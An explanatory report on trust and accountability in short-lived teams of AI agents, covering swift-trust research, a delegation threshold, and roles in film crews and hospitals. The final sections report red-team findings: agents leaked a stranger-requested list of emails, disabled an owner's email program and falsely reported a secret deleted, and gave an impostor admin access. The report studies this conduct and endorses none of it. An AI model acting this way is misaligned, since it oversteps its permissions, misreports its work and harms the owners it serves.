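# Trust and Accountability in Short-Lived Teams of AI Agents

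## What is a short-lived team of AI agents, and why is trust hard in one?

A short-lived team of AI agents is a group of AI programs that come together for one task, work on it for minutes or hours, and then disband. The members have not worked together before, and they sometimes belong to different owners. Programmers already use such teams to review code or to research a question from several sides at once, and agents acting for buyers have begun to deal with agents acting for sellers. Trust is hard in these teams because one agent has to act on another's work, often with little means of judging it. If the result is bad, the team that produced it may no longer exist.

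An agent is a program, driven by an AI model, that takes actions such as calling tools or messaging other agents to complete a task. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, defines an agent by whether its model works in a loop of planning a step, acting and observing the outcome.

An instance is one running copy of an agent. A popular agent may have thousands of instances running at once, each with its own conversation and its own mistakes. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) compares an instance to an individual aircraft, whose tail number can be used to look up its history of incidents and maintenance. An instance in a short-lived team is usually used for only one job, so it has no earlier history to look up.

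The operator is the person or organisation that runs an agent, and the principal is the one on whose behalf it acts. A bank that runs an agent for its own business is both. When a consumer uses an assistant that runs on a technology company's servers, the company is the operator and the consumer is the principal. The orchestrator is the agent that splits up a task, and a sub-agent is one that the orchestrator starts or hires to do part of it. A sub-agent that brings in its own sub-agents is their orchestrator. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, point out that delegation hands over authority and responsibility as well as work, and so raises the question of who is accountable for the outcome.

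### How a team forms, works and dissolves

Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the manual for an experimental feature of its coding agent, describes a team from start to finish. The user describes a job to one session, the lead, which starts teammates. Each teammate is a separate instance with its own context window, the text a model can take into account at once. Once the user has turned the feature on, a team can form without anyone asking for one.

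The lead writes a shared task list. A teammate that finishes one task takes the next free one, and a file lock stops two teammates from claiming the same task. The agents send messages through mailbox files. At the end, the lead asks each teammate to shut down, and the teammate can accept or reject the request with an explanation. When the session closes, the software deletes the file that lists the members but leaves the task list on the user's disk.

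Supervision inside such a team can be limited. When the lead is in planning mode, a new teammate must submit a plan before it changes anything, but the software approves the plan immediately, without the lead reviewing it. The teammate's edits and commands still go through permission prompts.

OpenAI offers developers a similar feature, in beta, for its GPT-6.2 models. A root agent can start sub-agents, message them, wait for them and interrupt them. By default, three sub-agents can be active at once, but there is no fixed limit on the total number of sub-agents or the depth of the tree. *Agent Swarm*, from Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, coordinates up to 300 sub-agents in parallel and needs no predefined roles. *SwarmBench* (2026), a benchmark of orchestrators, defines a swarm by the orchestrator's ability to create sub-agents during the run and give them different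 roles, tools and even underlying models as the task requires. The pattern is now common. In March 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) listed seven coding tools that have documentation for it.

Teams can also be very large. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* reports that roughly 10,000 agents worked on it over about 88 hours. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) counts those hours from the launch of the first agents. Staff moved others over from different problems later, so some worked for less time. The agents sent 2.7 million messages. Along the way, OpenAI pooled the most useful findings of separate groups and switched the agents to a further-trained version of their model.

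Nobody had to trust the agents' answer, though, because an AI model spent another 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Tomašev and colleagues give mathematical proofs as an example of work that allows "trustless" delegation, because a proof can be verified no matter who wrote it. Most work that people would like to delegate is harder to check.

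### One operator or several

All the teams described so far have a single operator, which gives their members a common authority. In OpenAI's Agents API, a service for running agents, sub-agents inherit the main agent's credentials for outside tools and share its file system. The main agent or the user can settle disagreements between sub-agents, and the operator can stop one that goes wrong and read its history afterwards. A common authority doesn't make the members good at their work, and copies of one model may well make the same mistakes.

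Teams that cross organisations lack a shared authority. *MPAC* (2026), a proposed coordination protocol, calls a system multi-principal when two or more independent principals each have an agent in it and none has authority over the others' agents. If two such agents disagree, no person or program above them both can decide. Each agent also holds information it is not allowed to share. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) recreated this situation in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* Every agent ran in its own sealed container, with private documents and credentials, and could reach the others only by message. The principals' interests matched in some scenarios and clashed in others. In more than 2,500 runs, they found no case of an agent checking a peer's factual claim against a source. A mistaken or dishonest claim can therefore pass through many agents, and how much they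 should check one another depends on the effort checking takes as well as on habit.

Some teams fall between these two kinds. Reid and colleagues put a middle tier between the single organisation and the open internet, in which several organisations deploy agents under agreed rules, as in a shared marketplace. A marketplace might expel a member that cheats but still be unable to read that member's internal records or halt its agent halfway through a job. In more open settings, agents start sub-agents on demand, and the chain of actions can cross four or five organisations' boundaries. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes the result as a chain that no single organisation can assemble or verify.

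Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) give a small example of the second kind in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, a draft submitted to the body that develops internet standards. A traveller asks an agent to book a cheap flight. The traveller's agent hires an agent run by a booking agency, which calls an agent run by an airline. Suppose the three agents have never dealt with one another before, and the team disbands when the ticket is issued, twenty minutes after the first message.

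| Agent | Operator | Principal | What the others cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traveller's agent | Company that runs the assistant | Traveller | Budget, calendar, the exact request |
| Agency's agent | Booking agency | Booking agency | Commissions, contracts with airlines |
| Airline's agent | Airline | Airline | Seats left, pricing rules |

The traveller's agent is the orchestrator. The agency's agent is its sub-agent and also acts as orchestrator to the airline's agent. All three principals want a sale, but not the same one, since the agency may earn more on a more expensive ticket. In Kühlewind and Birkholz's version, the traveller ends up with a non-cancellable business-class seat and cannot find out which of the three agents was at fault.

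### Trust, trustworthiness, reliability and accountability

Trust is the willingness to rely on another party that could fail, when its failure would do harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* treats trust as an attitude of the party that relies, and trustworthiness as a property of the party relied on, which requires at least competence and willingness to do the job. The two often don't match. For example, a traveller's agent may trust an agency that doesn't deserve it, or reject one that would have served it well.

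Reliability is narrower than trust. It is how often a party does the job properly, for whatever reason. Most philosophers think that trust involves more than reliance, because a person can betray someone, while even a reliable alarm clock can only disappoint them. Hu and Rong (2025) apply this distinction to software in *Inter-Agent Trust Models*. They argue that relying on a deterministic program requires only that it behave regularly, while trusting an agent requires an assumption about its motives or integrity.

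Whether an AI agent has motives in the required sense is a hard question, but a traveller booking a flight does not need to answer it. Incentives matter to the traveller because they can change how the agent behaves. The agency's agent might book faithfully in a hundred test runs and less faithfully once its instructions favour fares that pay commission. The test runs would then be poor evidence of its reliability under those instructions. A test score is therefore not enough for calibration, which means matching how far one party relies on another to how reliable the other is.

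Accountability concerns what happens after an agent acts. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a regulator or a customer. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. An instance that ended twenty minutes after it began can't explain its conduct or face consequences. For a short-lived team, accountability therefore means that someone can trace an action to an operator or principal that still exists. In the flight example, tracing the action is a separate problem.

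### The delegation threshold

Anyone who hands a task to a stranger without checking the work has to decide how reliable the stranger needs to be. In *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, a lecture from the early 1980s, the sociologist James Coleman treated the decision to trust as a bet. The bettor needs to know what there is to win, what there is to lose, and the chance of winning.

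Call the gain from good work G, the loss from bad work L, and the probability of good work p. Delegating unchecked then brings pG − (1 − p)L on average. Not delegating brings nothing. So delegation is worthwhile when

pG > (1 − p)L.

Adding pL to both sides gives p(G + L) > L, and therefore

p > L / (G + L).

The right-hand side is the delegation threshold. Coleman wrote the same condition as odds, p/(1 − p) > L/G, which shows that the threshold depends only on the ratio of loss to gain.

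Suppose the agency's agent saves the traveller €10 worth of effort, and a bad booking means a €90 change fee. The threshold is 90/100, or 0.90. If the bad booking is instead a non-cancellable business-class ticket that costs €990 more than the cheap fare, the threshold rises to 990/1,000, or 0.99. The agents and the effort saved are the same, but the tolerable failure rate has fallen from one in ten to one in a hundred.

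The probability in the formula is the chance that the whole job comes out right, so it falls as more agents have to do their part. If the agency's agent and the airline's agent each do their part properly 95 times in 100, and fail independently, the booking comes out right about 90.3% of the time. That is just above the first threshold and far below the second.

Accountability can lower L. If the agency has to refund €900 of the €990, the traveller's loss falls to €90 and the threshold returns to 0.90, even though the agency's agent works no better than before.

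The rule is a simplification. It assumes that the party is not averse to risk, and a traveller who cannot afford to lose €990 should require p to be above 0.99. It also allows for only two outcomes, although a booking can go slightly wrong in many ways. If the traveller's agent could have booked directly with the airline, G and L have to be measured against booking directly rather than against doing nothing. The larger difficulty is estimating p. Coleman observed that p is often the least well known of the three quantities, and that people look for information to move their estimate away from the point where the decision could go either way.

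### What a missing history removes

In Coleman's own example, a Norwegian shipowner telephoned Hambros, a merchant bank in London, on a Friday afternoon and asked for £200,000 within half an hour, because a shipyard in Amsterdam would not release his ship without payment. The manager arranged it in minutes, with no contract, and a bank in Amsterdam paid out, relying on a telex from Hambros. So trust is possible even when time is short. But it was the manager's job to know about people like the shipowner ("A merchant banker lives on his information"), and Hambros stood to gain future business from him. The agents in the flight example have as little time, but they have neither that kind of knowledge nor the prospect of future business.

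First, they lack evidence for p. An agent that is right 90% of the time has just under a 5% chance of completing 29 independent jobs in a row without a failure, so a clean run of 29 is fair evidence that the true figure is higher. Showing by the same standard that an agent is right more than 99% of the time takes 299 clean jobs. The traveller's agent has not seen the agency's agent do any. A single operator is better placed because it may have watched thousands of earlier instances of the same agent do similar work. Tomašev and colleagues describe a delegating agent's options in similar terms. It can do the task itself, give it to a sub-agent whose capabilities it fully knows, use an outside agent with which it has established trust, or use one it has never worked with. People in temporary groups often manage to work with strangers by trusting them before having any evidence about them, which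 researchers call swift trust. Agents may not have grounds to do the same.

The second loss is the prospect of future dealings. The philosopher Russell Hardin, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, held that trustworthy people are moved by their own interest in keeping a relationship going. Critics object that this describes mere reliability, but reliability is what the traveller wants. Suppose the agency can make an extra €40 by steering the traveller to a more expensive ticket, while a satisfied customer would come back ten times and bring in €8 each time. Honest service is then worth €80 in later business, so the agency loses money by cheating. If the customer will never return, or could not recognise the agency's agent on returning, the agency can make the €40 without losing the €80. The instance that steered the traveller will be gone in either case. Only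 the agency can lose business, and only if somebody connects the bad ticket with it and remembers the next time.

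## How do people who have never met come to trust each other at work?

Film crews, juries and rescue parties also disband when the job is done, and their members may have no shared past either. Yet they often rely on one another from the start. *Swift Trust and Temporary Groups* (Meyerson, Weick and colleagues, 1996) gives the best-known explanation. It argues that people bring trust with them, based on their beliefs about professions, roles and whoever put the group together, rather than building it from scratch. Other researchers have questioned how temporary such groups are, whether they need trust before they can act, and whether swift trust is trust at all.

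### What makes an organisation temporary

The theory draws on Goodman and Goodman's (1973) study of how actors, directors and other professionals work together to produce a play. They called such a group a temporary system, meaning a set of people with different skills who work jointly on a fairly complex task for a limited time. Grabher (2002), in *Cool Projects, Boring Institutions*, quotes their 1976 paper as saying that when people cannot fully divide up a complex task in advance, they have to "keep interrelating with one another" to find solutions. For example, a set designer may have to start building before the director has settled how the actors will move, and so has to rely on what the director says now.

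Lundin and Söderholm (1995), in *A theory of the temporary organization*, objected that mainstream organisation theory assumes organisations are, or should be, permanent. They described temporary organisations by four features: time, task, team and transition.

- Time means that the organisation has an end built into it, however far off. A ten-year dam project is temporary in this sense, while a shop that fails after a month is not.
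- The task is the organisation's reason to exist. Permanent organisations have goals, which guide decisions, whereas a task directs action.
- The team is the set of people who work on the task in the time available.
- Transition is the expectation that something will be different afterwards. A play that existed only as a script, for instance, will have reached the stage.

Janowicz-Panjaitan, Bakker and Kenis (2009), in *Research on temporary organizations*, reviewed later definitions and concluded that only the planned end is unique to temporary organisations. These organisations often also involve complexity, uncertainty and heavy dependence on colleagues, but permanent ones can too. Lundin and Söderholm also distinguished unique tasks from repeated ones. Repeated tasks can be easier for strangers to do together, because people who have done the same kind of job elsewhere can bring a routine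 with them.

### Vulnerability, uncertainty and risk

According to *Swift trust*, Thompson's (2014) review for the Canadian defence department, Meyerson and colleagues had in mind groups whose members have no history together, work together for a limited time and a specific purpose, and do not expect to work together again. Swift trust is the members' shared presumption that everyone is there because of relevant experience gained elsewhere, and nobody needs to verify this.

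A stunt performer may have to jump from a roof on the first day of filming, using a rope set up by a rigger they met that morning. The performer is vulnerable, because a mistake by the rigger could injure them, and uncertain how good the rigger is. Jumping means taking a risk. Meyerson and colleagues discuss vulnerability, uncertainty and risk, and offer a way to manage each.

Reputation helps people trust each other when they are vulnerable. The performer can be hurt, but the rigger also has something to lose if the next employer hears what happened. This is true even if the two never work together again. Meyerson and colleagues proposed that trust develops faster where the labour pool is smaller and the workers are more vulnerable. Grabher explains that news of how people perform spreads quickly in a small pool, so a reputation is easy to damage.

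The contractor, who assembles the group, matters for a similar reason. In a film this might be the producer or the stunt coordinator. Members who have no time to get to know everyone can trust the contractor instead, and the less time they have, the more this matters. A contractor with a good reputation to protect has a reason to hire carefully, so a performer who trusts the contractor can rely on the rigger the contractor hired.

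Roles reduce uncertainty. If the rigger behaves as riggers do, the performer has less to predict. Meyerson and colleagues therefore expected trust to form faster when people deal with one another as holders of roles than as individuals, and to suffer when someone acts inconsistently or when roles blur. They also thought that temporary groups depend more on categories, such as a person's occupation or industry, than on evidence about the individual, because categories reduce uncertainty faster. Thompson warns that quick judgements of this kind are more open to stereotypes, gossip and misplaced trust than judgements based on experience.

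Members handle the remaining risk by acting. According to Meyerson and colleagues, people in temporary groups often behave as if they already trusted each other, and this can produce the trusting behaviour they had assumed. When one person relies on a colleague and nothing goes wrong, others see that it is possible and do the same. Meyerson and colleagues expected swift trust to be most likely when members depend on one another moderately. A plausible reason is that people who hardly depend on one another have little need of trust, while those who depend on one another completely have too much to lose. Under the delegation threshold, a modest first step requires less confidence than the jump from the roof because the possible loss is smaller.

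### Which sources of trust matter most

Kroeger, Racko and Burchell (2021), in *How to create trust quickly*, compared these explanations in a survey. They drew seven possible bases of swift trust from the literature and asked 172 project managers about their last completed project. The managers answered separate questions about how much they had trusted the team's ability, integrity and benevolence (goodwill) in the early stages.

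Of the seven bases, only clear roles and the likelihood of working together again predicted all three kinds of trust. Role clarity was most closely linked to trust in the team's ability, with a standardised coefficient of 0.50. Managers who scored one standard deviation higher on role clarity scored half a standard deviation higher on trust in ability, other things being equal. The likelihood of future work together was most closely linked to trust in the team's benevolence (0.43). People's reputation from earlier work predicted only trust in their ability, and did so weakly (0.16). Certificates and membership of professional bodies predicted none of the three, and neither did acting as if trust were in place, although the managers reported doing so often.

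These results support Meyerson and colleagues' claims about roles more than their claims about early action. But the managers were recalling finished projects. Someone who enjoyed working with a team may remember its roles as clearer than they were, and may also be keener to work with it again. Part of the link could therefore exist because trust affected how managers remembered its supposed causes.

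If swift trust is strongest among people who may meet again, it is partly ordinary self-interest in an industry where people depend on future work and keep running into one another. The theory may therefore apply less well to people who don't expect to meet again.

### From first impressions to evidence

Robert, Dennis and Hung (2009), in *Individual Swift Trust and Knowledge-Based Trust*, proposed that trust forms in two stages. The first is swift trust, which people base on the category they place a new colleague in and on their own disposition to trust, a general expectation about whether others will keep their word. After seeing the colleague work, they base their trust on the colleague's ability, integrity and benevolence instead.

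In one experiment, 203 business students each looked at eight optical illusions, and all were told that their supposed result was "grounding-oriented". They then read about a fictional student project with three members. Tom had the same label as the students, while Jane and Peter had a different one. The students said how far they would trust each member, read an exchange in which the three worked on the project, and then answered again. In the exchange, Jane kept her promises but made errors, Peter was skilled but late, and Tom was caring but not much use.

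| What predicted belief in a member's trustworthiness | Before reading the exchange | After reading it |
|---|---|---|
| Student's disposition to trust | 0.317 | 0.034 (not significant) |
| Bias towards people with the same label | 0.132 | 0.025 (not significant) |
| Member's perceived ability | Not yet known | 0.422 |
| Member's perceived integrity | Not yet known | 0.298 |
| Member's perceived benevolence | Not yet known | 0.138 |

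The effects of disposition and the label nearly disappeared once the students had behaviour to judge. But students who had been more willing to rely on a member at the start were still somewhat more willing to do so at the end (0.217), even after controlling for what they now believed about the member and about the project's risk. Robert and colleagues attribute this to people interpreting new evidence in light of their first impression. Some of the effect may also come from people who tend to give high ratings whatever the question.

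Half the students read that the team met in person, and half that it worked by e-mail from different places. Both groups then read the same exchange, but the e-mail group saw more risk in the project, both before reading it (3.43 on average, against 2.69) and after (4.17 against 3.75). So distance made people more cautious even when their colleagues said the same things.

The experiment is good evidence that behaviour displaces first impressions, but weaker evidence about where those impressions come from. Robert and colleagues name five things that people may carry over from other settings (roles, rules, recommendations, categories and disposition), but they tested only the last two. All three fictional members were students with similar backgrounds, so participants could not rely on a profession, as the stunt performer can. The analysis also counted each participant's three ratings as separate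 cases, which makes small effects, such as the label's, look more certain than they are.

A later experiment, *Is This Even Relevant?* (Capiola, Fox and colleagues, 2023), tested how much a single fact about a stranger affects people's willingness to rely on them. It asked 50 people to imagine guarding a public venue with an unknown partner and to rate how likely they would be to rely on that partner, on a scale from 1 to 7. Among the 37 who considered both ratings relevant, the average was 6.23 for a partner with a five-star rating and 1.67 for one with a one-star rating. The experiment did not explain who had awarded the stars or for what. People making a quick decision may therefore give a lot of weight to a label without knowing what it is based on, at least in an imagined situation where they have no other information.

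### Are the strangers really strangers?

Janowicz-Panjaitan and colleagues report that Lundin and Söderholm attributed the effectiveness of temporary organisations partly to isolation, because a group left alone can experiment and finish the job. Grabher looked at what happens before and after the job and came to think that projects depend on permanent organisations and relationships, writing that "cool" projects rely on "boring" institutions.

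*The Project Ecology of Advertising* (Grabher, 2002) uses the term "project ecology" for the networks, districts and firms that surround a project. In this account, people who have worked well together on one project call on one another for the next, until they form a network that lies dormant between jobs. Those who work in the same district constantly hear rumours and recommendations, which Grabher calls noise, without having to look for them. Newcomers spend the idle periods between jobs watching experienced colleagues, and learn how members of the trade talk and behave. Firms provide training and preparation that a project's tight schedule and budget leave no room for. On this view, although the performer and the rigger have never met, their trust is based on the history of their trade rather than on a relationship between them.

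Swift trust based on professions works when they have clear boundaries, so that a specialist in one field can accept the work of a specialist in another without examining it. Grabher's best evidence comes from new media around 2000, where this part of the ecology was missing because job categories were fluid and overlapped. Grabher concluded that swift trust of this kind might be hard to mobilise there.

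Grabher and Ibert criticise earlier work for treating projects as if they had no history, surroundings or future. *The theory of temporary organization three decades later* (Sydow, Lundin and colleagues, 2025) describes the tension between a project's autonomy and its embeddedness in a wider context as classic and well researched. Lundin, who helped to found the theory, thus counts dependence on surroundings as part of it.

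The survey by Kroeger and colleagues supports Grabher only in part. The prospect of future work, which comes from the network around a project, mattered a great deal, but formal qualifications, the most institutional item on the list, did not matter at all. Grabher's paper draws on case studies and arguments from many industries and does not measure trust. It shows that temporary groups usually have many networks and institutions around them, but not that their members need these to trust each other.

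### Can a group act before it trusts?

Groups that form during disasters have much less structure around them. *Coordinating Expertise Among Emergent Groups Responding to Disasters* (Majchrzak, Jarvenpaa and Hollingshead, 2007) discusses the impromptu groups that form when official plans break down. A relief organisation may work alongside residents who simply have local knowledge or the stamina to help, and a company that has offered supplies. No contractor has chosen the members, and many have no professional role in a rescue.

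One reading is that groups of strangers coordinate through action without establishing trust first. Suppose a resident arrives at a flooded street with a boat. The others can ask for one trip to the nearest house, and for another if the boat comes back, without deciding whether the resident is trustworthy in general. Any trust they have by the end of the day is a result of the work.

This goes further than Meyerson and colleagues, who argue that people act early because they already presume the others are competent. In practice the two explanations can be hard to tell apart, since someone who gets into a stranger's boat has relied on the stranger, whatever they believed. The finding that acting as if trust existed had no effect among project managers doesn't show which explanation is right, because those managers had roles and future contracts to rely on, and the people in the flooded street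 may have had neither.

Action can replace trust only where a failure shows quickly and does little harm. If a boat carrying part of the street's medicine goes missing on its first trip, the street has not lost all its medicine. The stunt performer cannot test the rope this way, because a smaller jump would not show whether it holds at full height.

### Is swift trust really trust?

A performer who would jump for any rigger on a well-run production may not be trusting this particular rigger at all. Kramer, one of the theory's originators, wrote in 1999 (quoted in Thompson) that people trust the system of expertise behind a role more than the person in it. On this reading, swift trust is reliance on training, hiring and sanctions, and the individual is only the performer's point of contact with them. Kroeger and colleagues note that the sociologists Niklas Luhmann and Anthony Giddens saw the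 same reliance throughout modern life, in dealings with doctors, mechanics and police officers.

Defenders of the term can reply that the system leaves some risk. Training may guarantee that the rigger knows how to check a rope, but not that the rigger checked this one. The performer accepts that risk, which is enough for trust in the sense of a willingness to rely. If the rope failed because the rigger had skipped the check to go to lunch, the performer would probably also feel betrayed by the rigger, not just let down by the film industry. Most philosophers distinguish trust from mere reliance, and by their distinction that feeling of betrayal is a sign of trust.

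Both sides are partly right, because the performer relies on the industry for the rigger's skill and on the rigger for the care taken that day. A performer who doubts the rigger's skill should look at how the industry trains and selects its riggers, but one who doubts the rigger's care should look at this rigger or at the rope.

### A group with nothing around it

The rival accounts are easiest to tell apart in a group without the usual social context. Suppose six people who know each other only by username agree to translate a long document over a weekend. Nobody selected them, they don't know each other's professions, they have no acquaintances in common, and they will never use the usernames again.

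Meyerson and colleagues' propositions imply that trust among the six will form slowly, because they have no contractor to trust and no reputations at stake. Calling one member the reviser would clarify who does what, but anyone can take that title, so it isn't evidence of skill. They may instead judge each other by poorer categories, such as nationality guessed from the way someone writes.

The two-stage account suggests that the translators' initial trust in one another will depend more on how trusting each of them is than on how trustworthy the others are. In Robert and colleagues' study, disposition to trust was the stronger predictor among the students, who had little other information. In Kroeger and colleagues' study of managers, it did not predict trust once the analysis controlled for roles, future work and other factors. If the two-stage account is right, trusting translators will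 accept bad work and suspicious ones will reject good work until they have read one another's pages. That first stage could last all weekend if some of them read only one of the languages and so can't judge the translation.

On Grabher's view, the six will struggle to trust one another unless they find that they share a social setting outside the project, such as a translators' forum. Evidence that groups like this one regularly trust as fast as film crews do would count against his view. The action-first reading is more hopeful because it requires no trust at the start. The six can exchange a page each, drop anyone whose page is poor and continue. On this reading, trouble is expected only if the work can't be divided into small pieces that someone can check, or if the document has to go out before anyone has read it through.

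If swift trust is only reliance on institutions, the six translators will have none, but a substitute should be easy to supply. A guarantor who tests them and pays for their mistakes would be enough, even if they remained complete strangers. Grabher would expect a guarantor to help less, because people in a trade learn much of what they know about each other through gossip and shared habits, which a test does not capture.

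## What do roles do for a team of strangers?

If anyone on a team of six translators could take the title of reviser, the others would learn little from it. Colleagues learn much more when a hospital appoints a surgeon, because they know what surgeons do, can assume the hospital chose someone with the right training, and know that a careless surgeon may lose the job. A role can give strangers expectations about what its holder will do, grounds for thinking the holder competent, and some assurance that the holder will suffer for bad work. Human organisations usually provide all three together, so people can easily mistake them for one thing. An operator can give an AI agent a role in one sentence, but that sentence gives the other agents only the expectations.

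### Film crews, trauma teams and fire departments

In *Gaffers, Gofers, and Grips*, a study of film crews, Bechky (2006) concluded that temporary organisations are more stable and structured than people often think, because structured roles organise the work on each set and carry over from one production to the next. A gaffer, who runs the lighting, arrives knowing roughly what the job involves and works out the details with the crew. Crew members teach one another what they expect by thanking people enthusiastically, correcting them politely and joking about their roles. For instance, a joke about an assistant who moved a lamp can teach the assistant who is responsible for it.

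Bechky also describes how people in these roles build careers by moving between productions, so they expect to meet again, and how they can see one another's work on set. A careless gaffer is therefore likely to be noticed and remembered. In *Latitude or Latency?*, Bechky and Chung (2017) later compared film sets with equipment manufacturing and explained differences in coordination by how much an occupation shapes and controls its members' work.

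Klein, Ziegert and colleagues (2006), in *Dynamic Delegation*, studied hospital teams that last only 15 to 60 minutes. They interviewed 33 staff at an American trauma centre and spent over 250 hours watching teams treat about 175 badly injured patients. Each team had three possible leaders: the attending surgeon, who was the most senior; a fellow, who had recently finished specialist training; and a resident, who was still in training. When staff talked about leadership, they described what "the attending" or "the fellow" usually does, and rarely named individuals.

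Only one of the three led at any moment, but the lead could change within minutes. In one case the attending surgeon sat down about eight feet from the bed and left the fellow in charge. When the patient moaned in pain, the surgeon got up, questioned the fellow, ordered some tests and sat down again. An attending could always take over from a fellow or a resident, and a fellow from a resident, but never the reverse. Everyone knew this order, so nobody had to negotiate who could take over while treating the patient.

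How much a senior doctor left to a junior one depended on the 
situation and the people involved, not only on their positions. Seniors stepped in more when the patient's condition was urgent or unfamiliar, and some simply liked more control than others. They also judged the particular junior. One attending with two patients to treat had to decide about the fellow "whether I can trust them alone for the next ten minutes". The fellow's title guaranteed years of training, which gave the attending a starting minimum, but the attending learned the rest by watching the fellow work. Another attending explained that confident surgeons delegate more because they know they can repair a junior's mistakes. A repairable mistake does less harm, so a junior can be less reliable and still meet the delegation threshold.

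Rank also didn't always match skill. Many nurses knew more than the residents who ranked above them, and they fetched the attending when a resident was getting things wrong. The nurses could act almost independently because, as one attending put it, the attending signed a sort of blank order form and took responsibility for what they did.

Klein and colleagues studied a single, highly regarded centre and did not compare the results of different teams, so their study is better evidence of how the system worked than of how many lives it saved. Some team members had also worked together before.

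Emergency services use roles on a larger scale. The incident command system began in the 1970s as a way to organise the fight against forest fires. The US government later required its use at every level of government, according to the IBM Center for The Business of Government's *Adapting the Incident Command Model for Knowledge-Based Crises*. In 2001 Bigley and Roberts studied a fire department that used the system, and found that, though very bureaucratic, it could produce flexible and reliable organisations. They described "constrained improvisation", in which people adapt to events within closely specified roles. Klein and colleagues point out that Bigley and Roberts, too, stressed shared values and established routines. The firefighters had learned those routines before the fire, so the study doesn't show how well roles alone would work for people who hadn't.

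### Why well-defined roles can fail

*Team Scaffolds* (Valentine and Edmondson, 2015) describes an emergency department that had clear roles but coordinated badly. Any free nurse took a new patient's chart from a counter, worked on the case and put the chart back for any free resident, who left it for any free attending. A doctor might share six patients with six different nurses. Staff said they often had not known who else was treating a patient or where to find those colleagues.

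The hospital then split the department into four "pods", each with its own beds, computers and queue of patients. Each pod had places for one attending, one or two residents and usually three nurses. Staff joined a pod more or less at random for each shift, and all of them could change within five hours. People sometimes worked together for an hour before introducing themselves. Valentine and Edmondson call this kind of structure, which stays in place as the people change, a team scaffold. It consists of a boundary around a small set of roles, whose holders share responsibility for a whole task.

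| Average | Before the pods | After the pods |
|---|---|---|
| Time a patient spent in the department | 8.3 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Colleagues each person worked with in a day | 17.1 | 12.8 |

Deaths in the department did not increase. In the statistical analysis, the fall in the number of colleagues accounted for 38% of the pods' effect on patients' time. Staff said that nurses who had once crossed the room timidly to interrupt a doctor now felt entitled to ask why something was late. "You cannot hide from the pod," one attending said. But the pods also began to compete, and some nurses said people had become less willing to help outside their own pod.

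Other hospitals may not gain as much. This one had performed so poorly that a national benchmarking group considered it an outlier, and the redesign also standardised procedures, trained the staff and added computer alerts. But the nurses and doctors kept the same professional roles. The pods gave each of them a few identifiable colleagues who depended on their work and could see when it wasn't done.

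Software can set up structures of this kind. Retelny and colleagues (2014) built a system that assembled online freelancers into "flash teams" and managed the handover of work from one specialist to the next. The teams completed jobs such as designing a prototype in about half the working time of self-managed teams. Valentine and colleagues (2017) extended this to "flash organisations", in which software represented roles, teams and a hierarchy, and members could change the structure as the work went on. The software defined what a designer should do, but the freelancers had already learned their trades elsewhere, and they had a reason to take care because they could lose pay and future work.

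### What a written instruction gives an agent

In seconds, an operator can tell one agent that it is the programmer and another copy of the same model that it is the security reviewer. This helps the programmer send finished code to the right agent and helps the reviewer look for the right problems.

A team that needs to hear about problems can get very different behaviour from the same model by changing a few lines of its instructions. In *The Troy Moment*, Zhang (2026) gave agents seven software-repair tasks, each with a genuine bug and a test that no correct repair could pass. The agents were not allowed to change the test. When the instructions gave no guidance for this situation, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reported the problem to a human in all 13 runs in which it received no further message. When the instructions were to stop if it found a flawed test, it reported the problem in none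 of seven runs.

However, the same lines can produce different behaviour in different models. Under the first set of instructions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reported the problem in only two of 12 runs. Colleagues who know an agent's title but not its model may therefore misjudge how it will behave. Zhang also tested teams of three agents without assigning them different roles, and when the teams mixed different models, the models tended to specialise anyway. Sol often found the contradiction first, Fable reminded the others of the rules and called for a human, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash checked the findings. The mixed teams identified the contradiction in 19 of 21 runs, compared with 14 of 21 for teams of three Sols.

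An agent's title is not evidence of its competence. Calling an agent a security reviewer may make it search harder for flaws, but its colleagues still don't know how many it misses. The developer may have tested the underlying model on security problems, which is some evidence, but equally good evidence whatever title the operator gave the agent. A hospital's titles are more informative because the hospital gives them only to people who have qualified.

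The survey by Kroeger and colleagues does not necessarily contradict this, although clear roles predicted how far project managers trusted their teams and certificates did not. The survey measured the managers' trust, not whether the teams deserved it. Team members had presumably gone through some kind of hiring, so a clear role could be a reasonable sign of ability. If agents or their users respond to clear roles in the same way, a well-written title could raise their trust in an agent that nobody has selected or tested.

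The instruction also gives the agent nothing to lose, whereas a careless gaffer may not be hired for the next film. Adding "you are responsible for the result" may make the agent more careful, but it doesn't enable anyone to demand an explanation or compensation.

### How agents respond to claimed roles

"Owner" is also a role, and an agent may be able to identify its owner only from text. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents their own virtual machines, email, lasting memory and access to a chat server. Each agent had an owner. Over two weeks, twenty researchers tried to make the agents misbehave. Most of them did not own the agent they were dealing with. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, which newer models have since replaced.

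The agents did most of what strangers asked, as long as it didn't look harmful. One gave a researcher a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that researcher. The same agent disabled its owner's email program to protect a stranger's secret, and reported that the secret was gone although it was still in the mailbox. It also recognised an impostor in one conversation but accepted the same person as its owner in a new one, where it had no record of the first. It then deleted its stored memory and gave the impostor administrative access.

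The real owner still had influence. After a researcher had pressed this agent for over an hour to leave the server, its owner told it that the server was its own, and it immediately agreed to stay. But Shapira and colleagues argue that the agents could not reliably tell whom they served, and tended to satisfy whoever was most urgent, recent or forceful. They trace this partly to the way a language model receives its instructions and everything else it reads as one sequence of tokens, or pieces of text. A sentence naming the owner therefore reaches the model in the same form as a stranger's claim to be the owner.

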